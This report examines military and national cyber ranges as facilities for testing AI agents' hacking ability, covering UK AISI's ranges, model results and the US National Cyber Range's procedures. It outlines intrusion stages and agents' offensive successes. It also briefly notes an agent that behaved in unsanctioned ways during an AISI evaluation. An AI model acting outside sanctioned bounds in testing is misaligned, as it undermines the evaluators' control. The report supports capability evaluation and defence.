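# Military and national cyber ranges as models and facilities for testing AI intrusion

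## What cyber ranges are and why governments built them

A cyber range is a closed set of computers and networks where people can carry out attacks without harming real systems. The name comes from the shooting range. Armed forces use cyber ranges to train staff and test equipment, and universities, companies and police forces use them too.

These networks could now also be used to test AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, here a computer with hacking software, that chooses and carries out its own steps. The direct way to find out whether an agent can break into a network of several machines and move through it is to let it try. This trial, called an AI intrusion test, needs a target network that behaves like a real one but whose loss would hurt nobody. Governments already own such networks and have the staff and written procedures to run them, but AI testers still need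 to work out how much they can reuse.

Test engineers call the thing whose performance they measure the "system under test." In most military tests, that is the defended system, such as a command network or a new firewall, but in an AI intrusion test it is the attacker.

### The parts of a range

*Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines a range as an interactive representation of an organisation's network, systems and applications, connected to a simulated internet. The simulated internet includes traffic, web pages and email, and the range may contain real hardware.

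The target network is the part of the range under attack, and it consists of desktops, servers, and the routers and firewalls between them. The attackers use separate machines, and in an AI intrusion test the agent controls one of these. Background traffic imitates ordinary work on the network. Without it, all the traffic would come from the attacker, and a defender would have nothing to search through. *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges* (Hwang and Bush, 2015), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, compares several ways to produce this traffic. Recordings of real traffic look convincing but cannot react to events on the range. Programs that model users can, but they take much more work to write.

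A range's instruments record activity from keystrokes down to single network packets. They become less reliable as a red team (the attackers in a test or exercise) takes over the machines they run on. Hwang and Bush therefore prefer to check whether attackers have knocked out a service by using a "heartbeat", a regular signal that stops when the service does, rather than a processor monitor, which may work improperly on an overloaded machine.

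The last part is the control staff. One person usually coordinates an event, which is a single booked use of the range from planning to clean-up. The coordinator decides when to patch a system or rerun a failed trial. Hwang and Bush want those decisions recorded in a time-stamped log, because analysts cannot tell valid data from invalid without it.

*A Survey of Cyber Ranges and Testbeds* (Davis and Magrath, 2013), written for the Australian defence department, gives two reasons for not running tests on a working network. An attack may damage services that people depend on, and nobody fully controls the network, so nobody can repeat a test exactly.

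### Emulation and simulation

Emulation runs a network's real software on virtual machines, which are computers imitated in software. Simulation instead computes an abstract model of the network.

In a simulation, a file server that runs an old program with a known flaw is a row in a table, which records the flaw and a 70 per cent chance that an attack will succeed. The attacker chooses to attack that server, and the computer draws a random number to decide whether the attack succeeds. In an emulation, the old program itself is running, and the attacker has to send the actual bytes that trigger the flaw. If the bytes are wrong, nothing happens, or the server crashes.

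Davis and Magrath describe a commercial appliance that simulates hundreds of thousands of machines in one box, at a fraction of the cost of emulating them, but an operator cannot interact with those machines as with real ones. Another simulator in their survey, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, represented each attack by its type, its target, and features such as skill and stealth. It produced no packets, but it didn't need to, because its purpose was to generate alarms for testing analysts' tools.

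Such a simulation would be useless for an AI intrusion test, because the 70 per cent in the example is the modeller's guess at the quantity the test should measure. A simulated network also allows only the moves its author thought of, while an agent on a real system may find a forgotten password file.

Many ranges combine the two methods, emulating the most important machines and simulating the others around them. The aim is fidelity, which is how closely the range behaves like the network it represents in the ways that matter to the test. When an attack is scripted, the designers know in advance which machines need high fidelity, but an AI agent chooses its own path, so every machine it can reach has to be realistic enough to break into.

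### The course of an intrusion

A small ministry might have forty desktops, a web server, a file server, and a central server that holds every account and password. An attacker would want to control that central server.

The attacker begins with *reconnaissance*, checking from outside which machines respond and what software they run. The attacker then gains a *foothold*, the ability to run commands on one machine, by exploiting a flaw in the web server or getting an employee to open a malicious attachment. Usually the attacker next installs something that will survive a restart, to avoid breaking in again.

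The first account often has few privileges. *Escalation* means gaining an administrator's account on the same machine, perhaps through a second flaw. During *discovery*, the attacker finds out which other machines are on the network, who logs in to them and where passwords are stored. A password from the first machine may also work on a second, and moving from machine to machine is called *lateral movement*. The attacker may repeat these steps several times before reaching the central server. *Control* of that server gives the attacker control of nearly everything else, enough to copy files, create accounts or shut the ministry down.

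Security companies publish more formal versions of this sequence. Hwang and Bush recommend one of them, Mandiant's Attack Lifecycle, as the basis for most attack patterns on a range. A scenario consists of a network with its weaknesses, a starting position and a goal. It need not cover the whole sequence, because the starting position can be at any stage. One scenario might start the agent outside the firewall, while another might start it with a foothold inside and test only whether it can get further. A run is one complete attempt at a scenario, starting from a fresh copy of the network. The stages also let a tester distinguish an agent that never got in from one that got in and then got stuck.

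### Four uses and the designs they lead to

Governments use cyber ranges to test equipment, train people, rehearse operations and do research. One facility can serve all four purposes, but the best design differs for each.

Staff who use a range to test equipment need to find out whether a finished product meets its requirements. They need an exactly documented configuration and instruments that don't disturb what they measure. Michael VanPutte, who managed the national range programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, drew up a table in 2009 comparing this work with research. In VanPutte's *The Future of Cyber Experimentation and Testing*, operational testing deals with production systems and current commercial technology, and checks whether a system does what its buyers asked for.

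Ranges for training are designed around the people who use them. The most demanding form of training is the live-fire exercise, in which a red team carries out real attacks on systems while blue teams defend them. The range has to look and feel like a workplace and respond to whatever the trainees do, so recorded traffic is of little help. Hwang and Bush observe that commanders need to see the effect of an attack on the mission, while network defenders need the trail of bits it leaves. A range can therefore fake that trail for training commanders, but not for training defenders.

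To rehearse an operation, a state builds a copy of one particular enemy network. The best-known case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *On the Use and Strategic Implications of Cyber Ranges in Military Contexts* (Dwyer, Moog and colleagues, 2023) reports that its makers tested it at least partly at the Dimona nuclear plant in Israel and at Oak Ridge in the United States. A generic network would not have been enough, because the testers needed details as fine as the frequency band of the motors, and such details come from intelligence work inside the target. Ranges of this sort tend to have real hardware, vetted staff and strict separation from other networks. They are also the least visible. Dwyer and colleagues know of no other public example of such extensive fine-tuning.

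Research on a cyber range requires speed and tolerance for failure, because the systems are unstable prototypes and the hypothesis may change midway. VanPutte's table therefore lists rapid reconfiguration, rapid reset to a clean state and more expert technical staff as requirements.

No existing use of cyber ranges fully matches an AI intrusion test. Research is the closest, because the tester also wants to break things, reset and try again. But the AI attacker is as unpredictable as a human red team in an exercise, and the result may need to be as reliable as that of a formal equipment test if a government bases a decision on it.

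In practice, testing and training share facilities. The Test Resource Management Center (TRMC) is the Pentagon office that runs the present form of the US national range, and its *National Cyber Range Complex* lists testing, workforce training and mission rehearsal together in its mission. A 2017 TRMC briefing put training at about half of the range's support, although DARPA had designed the range for research and testing. But the law separates the two more firmly. Since 2014, a section of the U.S. Code, *Executive agents for cyber test and training ranges*, has required the Secretary of Defense to name one senior official for test ranges and another for training ranges. Anyone who wants to bring an AI agent to an American range therefore has to know whether they are using it for testing or training.

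### Why governments built them

Some American ranges are older than the national one. Davis and Magrath trace LARIAT, a test network with simulated users, back to 1997. In 2002, the US Air Force defended a practice network against attackers in an exercise called Black Demon. These facilities were separate and mostly small. The largest of that period may have been the military's Information Operations Range, which opened in 2006 and, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA builds Cyber Range to test security measures*, ran more than 100 experiments a year.

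The push for something bigger came on 8 January 2008, when President George W. Bush signed a directive creating the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative. Nextgov's *The Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative* (2009), published while most of the contents were still secret, reported that the initiative followed a string of attacks on federal agencies' computers. The Obama White House later released a summary, also titled *The Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative*, that lists twelve parts. The ninth called for "leap-ahead" technology that would improve security by orders of magnitude and be ready within five to ten years.

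Claims that large need to be checked somewhere. According to AFCEA's *Defense Researchers Developing National Cyber Test Range*, the initiative required a dedicated test network, and DARPA got the job of developing it. The agency asked for ideas in May 2008 and hired seven contractors in January 2009. In February 2010 it gave Lockheed Martin and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory $31 million to build prototypes.

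VanPutte complained mainly that the existing ranges took too long to use. Engineers configured them by hand, which could take weeks or months, and booked tests far ahead on rigid schedules. VanPutte told Route Fifty that DARPA did not want to spend six months on a test and another three on the analysis. Davis and Magrath report that early presentations of the national range also made a kind of fairness argument by contrasting American staff, who practised on small isolated networks, with their adversaries, who could try out their tools on real American networks with real users.

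DARPA wanted researchers to be able to test a system until it failed, reset it and test it again, with automated "humans" opening email in the background. Someone testing AI would want much the same, though nobody had AI agents in mind as attackers. DARPA intended the range for industry and universities as well as the armed forces. TRMC now describes its customers as the communities of the Defense Department, a narrower group.

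In Europe, ranges developed mostly around exercises. A wave of cyberattacks hit Estonia in 2007, and the country set up its own range in 2011, according to EUCOM's *Cyber Estonia*. That range became the basis of NATO's after the alliance's 2014 summit in Wales, according to its operator, CR14. It also hosts Locked Shields, a large yearly live-fire exercise. By August 2022, Dwyer and colleagues could identify military uses of ranges in 36 of the 46 European and North American states they studied. They relied on public documents, mainly in English, which seldom reveal what a range is for.

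China has built ranges on a larger scale. *Downrange* (Cary, 2022) found that 19 of its 34 provinces had built or were building them, for purposes from teaching to national defence. CSET, the Washington research centre that published the survey, notes that a yearly competition in Chengdu imitates Locked Shields.

Exercise ranges and DARPA's programme have different strengths. The organisers of exercise ranges have experience with live, inventive attackers, but they prepare for one big event. DARPA's programme aimed for automation and repetition, which are harder to add later.

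### What an AI intrusion test needs

A tester can judge any range by five needs.

1. Fresh copies. Each run has to start from an identical network, because an agent that finds the last run's stolen passwords or open back doors has an easier task. Hwang and Bush treat the return to a known baseline as a basic function of a range. The speed varies enormously: the Air Force's SIMTEX system could reset its automated attack scenarios in less than ten minutes.

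2. Many runs. An AI agent does not behave the same way twice. If it succeeds in one run out of ten, a single trial will miss the ability nine times out of ten, and a tester needs 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. With ten-minute resets, the waiting between those runs adds up to less than five hours. With weeks of manual work before each run, the test would take more than a year.

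3. Complete logs. The range has to record what happened on the network, and the tester also needs the agent's side: every command, every reply, the text that the model wrote in between, and the exact version of the model. The logs belong on machines that the agent cannot reach, since an intruder with administrator rights can alter whatever is stored on the machines it holds.

4. Isolation. The agent is there to break into things, and it must not be able to reach anything outside the range. A human red team knows where the exercise ends and will stop there. A tester cannot assume that of an agent, so the barrier has to be technical.

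5. A way to reach the model. The most capable models run in their developers' data centres. The agent's computer on the range has to send what it sees to the model and wait for the next command, which means a connection out of a network that exists in order to have none. The alternative is to install the model inside the range. That is feasible for models with downloadable weights, given enough hardware, but for the others it depends on the developer's consent.

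## How governments test AI models for intrusion today

The most detailed government results on AI intrusion come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI tests leading models before and after release and has had a series of ranges built for this. The Last Ones imitates a small company's network, and Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the hardest of the series, imitates a company with good defences. In results published on 1 December 2026, two OpenAI models broke into it in every run that finished. The United States also tests models for hacking ability, but its main process is classified.

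### Why AISI commissioned its own ranges

AISI designed its first automated hacking tests in 2023 as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a vulnerable server and looks for a hidden string of text, the flag. A program can grade an attempt by comparing the player's answer with the flag, which suits AISI because it often has access to an unreleased model for only a short time.

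In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025), a member of the institute's staff, explained the problems with public hacking challenges. Players publish their solutions online, so a model may already have seen them. Most challenges use only Linux, while an intruder in a company has to know Windows. The targets are at most a handful of small virtual servers that are all connected to each other, so one scan shows the agent most of the network. Hardly any challenge includes the monitoring that a real intruder must evade. Designers also leave out long searches and dead ends because players would find them boring, but Ghanem thought these were probably where AI agents get stuck.

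According to Ghanem, AISI then looked at existing ranges and found them "not quite right" for measuring the risk from advanced models. Some suppliers had designed theirs for scripted tools or for the reinforcement-learning systems of the early 2020s. The largest market was training people, and training ranges tend to demonstrate one flaw at a time, with few opportunities to go wrong. Ghanem suggested that better ranges were scarce because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks.

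The talk did not mention military ranges. AISI does not appear to have explained publicly why it has not borrowed one, or said whether it ever asked. It may be because AISI has only short access to unreleased models, while customers book these ranges far ahead, but this is a guess.

AISI's engineers run a hypervisor, the software that hosts virtual machines, on powerful physical servers and build each network inside it. They considered extending the lighter system that runs their capture-the-flag challenges, but it didn't work well with operating systems other than Linux or with realistic monitoring. They were also wary of programs that generate ranges automatically from a stock of flaws. In a real company, a document on one machine may describe another part of the network, and these programs have trouble producing clues that fit together this way.

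SpecterOps, an American security company, did much of the work. In a statement on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks the company for designing and building the ranges used in the institute's first range paper. SpecterOps now sells hosted ranges for AI evaluation, with dozens of ready-made scenarios and many copies running at once. Testers without their own range can therefore rent one, which may be quicker than asking a military for access to its range.

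### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 14 hours. Cooling Tower has 7 steps and ends in an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with a foothold because, according to Ghanem, attackers have many ways of getting initial access and AISI wanted to know what an agent could do afterwards. Nobody defends either network during a run.

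*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on both ranges. The testers varied the budget, which they counted in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to performance, and the testers saw no levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Running an agent with more tokens takes more money but no more skill, so a tester who stops at a small budget will underestimate what a richer attacker could get from the same model.

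The best single run reached 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI estimated was equivalent to about 6 of the expert's 14 hours. The remaining ten steps account for the other eight hours, so on average each would take a person about three times as long as one of the first 22. Step counts are useful for recording where agents stop, but the steps do not represent equal amounts of work. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and no run got beyond 3.

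Newer models soon surpassed those results. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Anthropic then gave AISI a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The budget was up to 100 million tokens, and AISI thought a larger one would probably have improved the results further.

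With ten runs each, the difference between 3 and 6 could be due to chance alone. AISI still concluded from the comparison that a later version of a model can change the estimate of what AI can do, even if the developer never announces a new release. A test report that gives only the product name is therefore incomplete.

AISI measures the speed of progress with a suite of shorter, separate hacking tasks rather than with the ranges, because it had only two ranges. Each task has an estimate of how long an expert would take, and the longest takes 12 hours. In February 2026 the institute calculated that the length of task that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend and came close to exhausting the suite, even though AISI capped them at 2.5 million tokens per task.

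Success on the two ranges showed that a model could take over a poorly secured network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview "can exploit systems with weak security posture". The institute announced that it would add active defences and build harder ranges, and since April it has built a series of these ranges, including Zero Energy.

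### Zero Energy

Designers of earlier AISI ranges planted a weak route for the agent to find, but they planted none in the Zero Energy range. According to the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to see whether a model could find and use an attack path by itself in a network that experts had reviewed for security. AISI built the range with SpecterOps over five months. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency and part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped to review the design as an adviser but did not own the range.

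The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate "forests" of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that holds a company's accounts and permissions: one for corporate staff, one for managing the network and one for research. An administrator of one forest does not automatically have control over another. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, and the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run software that automatically looks for malicious programs.

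Each agent started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. It could reach the network but had no account on it. Its goal was to obtain the password hash of the built-in administrator in the research domain. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an intruder on a Windows network can often log in with the hash alone. AISI gave the agents no guidance beyond this goal and no internet access.

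GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, reached it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or a different prompt might have changed the result.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
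|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, all 12 runs would have cost about $2,000, which is little compared with the cost of five months of specialist work on the range. Once two models succeed on every run, evaluators can no longer compare them by success rate, only by time and cost.

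Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, dates the GPT-6.2 Astra test to 10 to 13 November, before the model's release. Those four days contain 96 hours, but twelve runs with that median and that fastest time add up to at least 124 hours, so AISI must have run several copies of the network at once.

The agents' methods surprised AISI more than their speed. The agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography, protocol analysis and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. The planted routes in those ranges may partly explain why, because an agent that can reach the goal with a known technique does not need to invent one.

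A network without a planted route also has a drawback, because nobody knows in advance whether there is a way in. If all three models had failed, AISI could not have told whether they lacked the skill or the network lacked an opening. Because the two Astra models succeeded, Sol's failures are informative about its skill.

The strongest reservation about the result concerns where the agent started. A configuration error in the range's router let an agent forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network. From the Kali machine, it could reach protected services and the central servers without first breaking into any of the company's outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards the runs as having effectively begun from "assumed compromise", as if the attacker already had a foothold. The 12 out of 12 result is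 therefore good evidence that the agent can move through a hardened network, but weak evidence that it can get into one. The next version of the range will test the two abilities separately, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

Some of the company's defences were also missing. No security team watched the network, and neither people nor AI responded to alarms, so the runs could not show whether an agent would escape notice. AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well on virtual machines inside other virtual machines, the nested design that Ghanem had described. The group includes Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets from theft, so switching it off may have mattered in a test whose goal was a login secret. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

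The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that most companies have. Thesis9 points out that a smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to search. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human adviser could improve them.

AISI ran the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. That is the right choice for a test of ability, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. But it means the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could get from the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes this clear in its introduction.

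Both OpenAI and the British government have used the findings. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk scale, and AISI said its tests supported the rating. One of OpenAI's criteria for that rating is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC advises that frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

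Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected models to take much longer to beat the range. AISI had meanwhile changed its testing security after an agent behaved in unsanctioned ways during a routine cyber evaluation. An AISI incident report describes the behaviour.

### The American order and the classified process

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, the central role in judging how well AI models hack. The order allowed 60 days for two tasks.

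One was a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others. Officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order does not specify whether the process involves whole networks or only separate tasks, so "benchmarking" could cover anything from a set of puzzles to a range like Zero Energy.

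The other was a framework for cooperation with AI companies. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which may happen before the public release. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners. The framework is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a basis for mandatory licensing.

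Thirty days is short for a range test. AISI's runs with GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, but the network was ready before they started. If a range needed even a few weeks of preparation for each test, most of the thirty days would be over before the first run.

A White House official said the framework was ready by the deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was taking a key role in the testing, but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

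The order does not name any test facility. There appears to be no public evidence that confirms or rules out the use of the National Cyber Range or any other defence range. Using one would make administrative sense, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which owns the ranges. But because the process is classified, outsiders cannot use it to check how well a defence range works for testing AI.

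### NIST's centre and the national laboratories

The standards agency NIST has done the more visible American testing. Its AI centre was announced in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made it the industry's main point of contact for testing, and gave it the lead on unclassified evaluations of national security risks. The 2026 order does not mention the centre and lists the director of NIST only among the officials whom the responsible departments must consult.

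The centre's early published work on hacking did not use a range. Working with AISI in December 2024, it tested OpenAI's o1 model on 40 public capture-the-flag challenges, a kind of test that AISI was already moving away from. The model solved 45 per cent of the challenges.

In November 2024 the centre had also formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its members included the Defense Department, with the NSA, as well as the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to contribute expertise and technical infrastructure to joint tests on subjects including cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. This could have given AI testers access to government ranges, including several of the country's large emulated networks. No result of an AI intrusion test by the taskforce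 appears to be public.

In January 2026, Anthropic published an account of a project with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which belongs to the Energy Department. The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's model, reproduce an attack on a range that emulated the control systems of a water treatment plant. Claude finished in about three hours, and the researchers estimated that an expert would have needed several weeks.

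The work was meant to help defenders, who rebuild known attacks to check whether their protections would stop them. People chose the attack, and the model had to make it work. The three hours therefore measure how much labour a model can save a laboratory, but are little evidence of how often an agent would find its own way into the plant. This use of the facility still comes close to an AI intrusion test, because the agent had to send working commands to an emulated industrial network. AISI's Cooling Tower is a related test, but it scores the agent's progress over repeated runs.

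National laboratories have also tested defensive AI. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) mentions a range that Oak Ridge National Laboratory assembled to evaluate security tools based on machine learning.

The laboratories' ties with AI companies have since expanded. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, under its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The programme's stated aims are discovery, energy and national security, and intrusion testing is at most a small part of that.

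### Exercise scenarios with AI defenders

The clearest public case of an AI intrusion test using military exercise material comes from companies. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues work mostly for Alias Robotics, a Spanish security firm, but three of the nine work for CYBER RANGES, a Cypriot company that runs exercises for armed forces, governments and businesses. CYBER RANGES provided unpublished scenarios for the test, some imitating particular hacking groups and others modelled on military intelligence operations.

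Ghanem raised the problem that agents can look up published solutions, and agents in the study did so. Unpublished scenarios prevent this, but outsiders cannot examine them, and the supplier has an interest in how they are perceived.

The researchers first let an attacking agent work alone on three kinds of network. It attacked two labs from Hack The Box, a hacking training site. It captured all five flags in one lab in 77 minutes, and 52 per cent of the flags in the other, a network of 15 machines. On MHBench, an open-source research platform, it captured 67 of 164 flags across eight scenarios. On the supplier's scenarios, it took control of the Windows domain every time. The agent did worst on a free research platform and best on professional exercises, which suggests that "military-grade" is a poor guide to how hard a scenario is for an AI agent.

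Next, the researchers added an AI defender, which could close weaknesses, look for intruders and respond during the attack. On MHBench they compared three arrangements: one defender on a machine that the attacker had to pass, a separate defender on every machine, and a single defender with full control of all machines. Each session lasted 60 minutes. With the best arrangement, the attacker's share of the flags fell from 100 per cent to zero on both a 6-machine and a 30-machine network.

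Results in the supplier's scenarios were more mixed. In the intelligence scenario, the attacker took all 16 machines when alone and none against a defender. In a scenario based on a company, it progressed a third as fast against a defender and took about 6 of the 13 machines instead of 11, a drop of 45 per cent.

A smaller model, alias2-mini, did as well as Opus 4.6 at defending the intelligence scenario, where the network was already hardened. In the company scenario it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 but then responded badly, failing to change the stolen passwords and locking itself out. The attacker again took 11 machines, as many as with no defence.

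Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI defenders keep a range from going out of date. A fixed network becomes easy as models improve, whereas a defender can improve along with the attacker without anyone redesigning the scenario. This is an attractive answer to what happened to Zero Energy, but it changes what the score means, because an attacker's success now depends on the defender's skill. If a new model takes over half as many machines as an old one, the reason may be a better defender. To compare attackers over the years, testers would have to keep one defender unchanged, and that defender would also go out of date.

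The defenders also had advantages that a company's security staff often lack. In the strongest arrangement, one agent had full rights on every machine from the start and could shut down services or change settings without disrupting any employees' work. A fall to zero under those conditions shows that an active defence can stop the attacker in an hour, but not how an ordinary security team would do over several days. Still, the comparison addresses the largest gap in AISI's results from The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy, which had no active defenders.

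The table lists the ranges and processes described above. Only the exercise scenarios, which belong to a company, have a documented link to military customers.

| Facility | Owner | Purpose-built or reused | Subject of the test | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | AISI; built by SpecterOps | Purpose-built | AI attack on an undefended company network, from a foothold | Steps by model and budget; full solutions in 10 runs |
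| Cooling Tower | AISI; built by SpecterOps | Purpose-built | AI attack on an industrial control system, from a foothold | Average and best steps; full solutions in 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | AISI; built with SpecterOps | Purpose-built | AI attack on a hardened network with no planted route | Runs solved, time, tokens, cost and limits |
| US classified benchmarking | Facility not public | Not public | Cyber capabilities of frontier models | The order; no results |
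| Emulated water plant | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Unclear | AI reconstruction of a chosen attack | Time taken, against an estimate for experts |
| Exercise scenarios | CYBER RANGES | Reused | AI attack with and without an AI defender | Machines taken; scenarios remain private |
| MHBench | Open-source project | Reused | AI attack with and without AI defenders | Flags captured |
| PRO Labs | Hack The Box | Reused | AI attack without defenders | Flags captured |

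## How the US National Cyber Range prepares and runs a test

The National Cyber Range is a Pentagon facility where engineers build custom networks for customers to attack or defend. It began as one site in Orlando, Florida, and is now a complex of four. No AI test at the range has been made public, so an AI tester has to judge it by how it serves its usual customers, who mostly test military systems or train cyber units.

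### From DARPA's prototype to four sites

Lockheed Martin and Johns Hopkins each built a prototype for DARPA, and the range that went into service was at Lockheed Martin's site in Orlando. According to *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012), a DARPA statement, several defence organisations carried out seven large experiments there during a one-year trial phase. In October 2012, the range passed from DARPA to TRMC, the Pentagon's test office, which turned the research project into a scheduled service with regular customers. Lockheed Martin kept operating it. Nextgov's *Army Awards No-Bid Cyber Range Deal to Lockheed Martin* (2014) reported that the company's five-year contract was worth $14 million and that no other company could bid.

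By March 2017, the staff had run about 140 events. In *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), the Office of the Secretary of Defense asked Congress for money to start building a second high-capacity range.

NAVAIR (2023), the Navy's aviation command, lists four sites with different specialities. Orlando trains operational forces, Charleston works on ships and submarines, Eglin serves the Air Force, and Patuxent River tests aircraft and their subsystems. Eglin's facility had its ribbon-cutting only on 25 June 2026 (King, 2026, in *NCRC*). All four use the same core architecture and tools, so someone testing AI should be able to build a scenario at one site and repeat it at another.

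### One event from request to report

Suppose an Army office is buying a command system and wants to know whether an intruder in a neighbouring supply network could reach it. The office contacts TRMC, which assigns a test director. In a series of meetings, the director, the range's specialists and the office agree on the purpose of the test, the network it needs and the data to collect. They also identify anything the engineers must develop first.

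Some customers prepare with a "cyber table top", a wargame played through discussion. Tamburello (2016) explained in *Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range* that the exercise sorts threats into those that need a test, those that need more analysis and those that carry too little risk to test. This helps a red team with limited time. However, an AI agent may take a route that the table top ruled out.

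The customer can choose how much of the work to do. *The National Cyber Range* (Christensen, 2015), written by the range's director at the time, describes two extremes. In one, the range staff deliver a finished network and clean up afterwards, while the customer does everything else. In the other, the staff run the whole test and the customer only reviews it from time to time. The director also kept a list of events in planning and a schedule of confirmed ones, and the staff formally added or moved events at a monthly review.

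The meetings produce a test specification, and software then builds much of the test environment. Engineers define the test in one tool. Other tools select machines from a common pool, connect them as the test requires, and install and configure the software. If the command system includes hardware that the range cannot copy, the Army office can connect its own as a "black box". According to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range*, this does not require a new security approval for the range.

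Automated tools also check the finished network, presumably by comparing it with its specification, though public briefings do not explain the method. Such a comparison would have caught the router error in AISI's Zero Energy range only if the specification listed the connections that must fail as well as those that must work. The specification for an AI test therefore needs to include both.

Once the network is ready, the range can go "hot" and the attack can start. The red team may sit in Orlando or work from its own base over a secure link. Sensors record the data the customer asked for, and the testers review results as they come in and adapt the test if necessary.

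After the test, the staff write a report, store or delete the data, and sanitize the equipment. They then ask the customer to fill in a survey. The data belong to the customer, and the range shares them only with the customer's approval.

According to Christensen's briefing, automation cut timelines from "weeks or months to hours or days". That almost certainly excludes the planning meetings, for which the public briefings give no typical duration. The number of events allows a rough check on the rest. The range scheduled or carried out 58 events in the 2016 fiscal year, and it paused in mid-August for new hardware and a security review (National Cyber Range, 2017). Using four test beds for the ten and a half months before the pause gives about 180 test-bed weeks, or at most about three weeks per event on average, including building and cleaning. The limit may be somewhat higher because the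 range also used spare equipment, but most events probably took days or weeks rather than months.

### Separating tests at different classification levels

The National Cyber Range uses one pool of machines for both Top Secret and unclassified tests. Separate equipment for each level would be simpler, but much of it would sit idle between events. The range's Multiple Independent Levels of Security (MILS) architecture divides the pool into test beds that cannot exchange data. Once a machine has been sanitized, it can be reused in a test at a different level.

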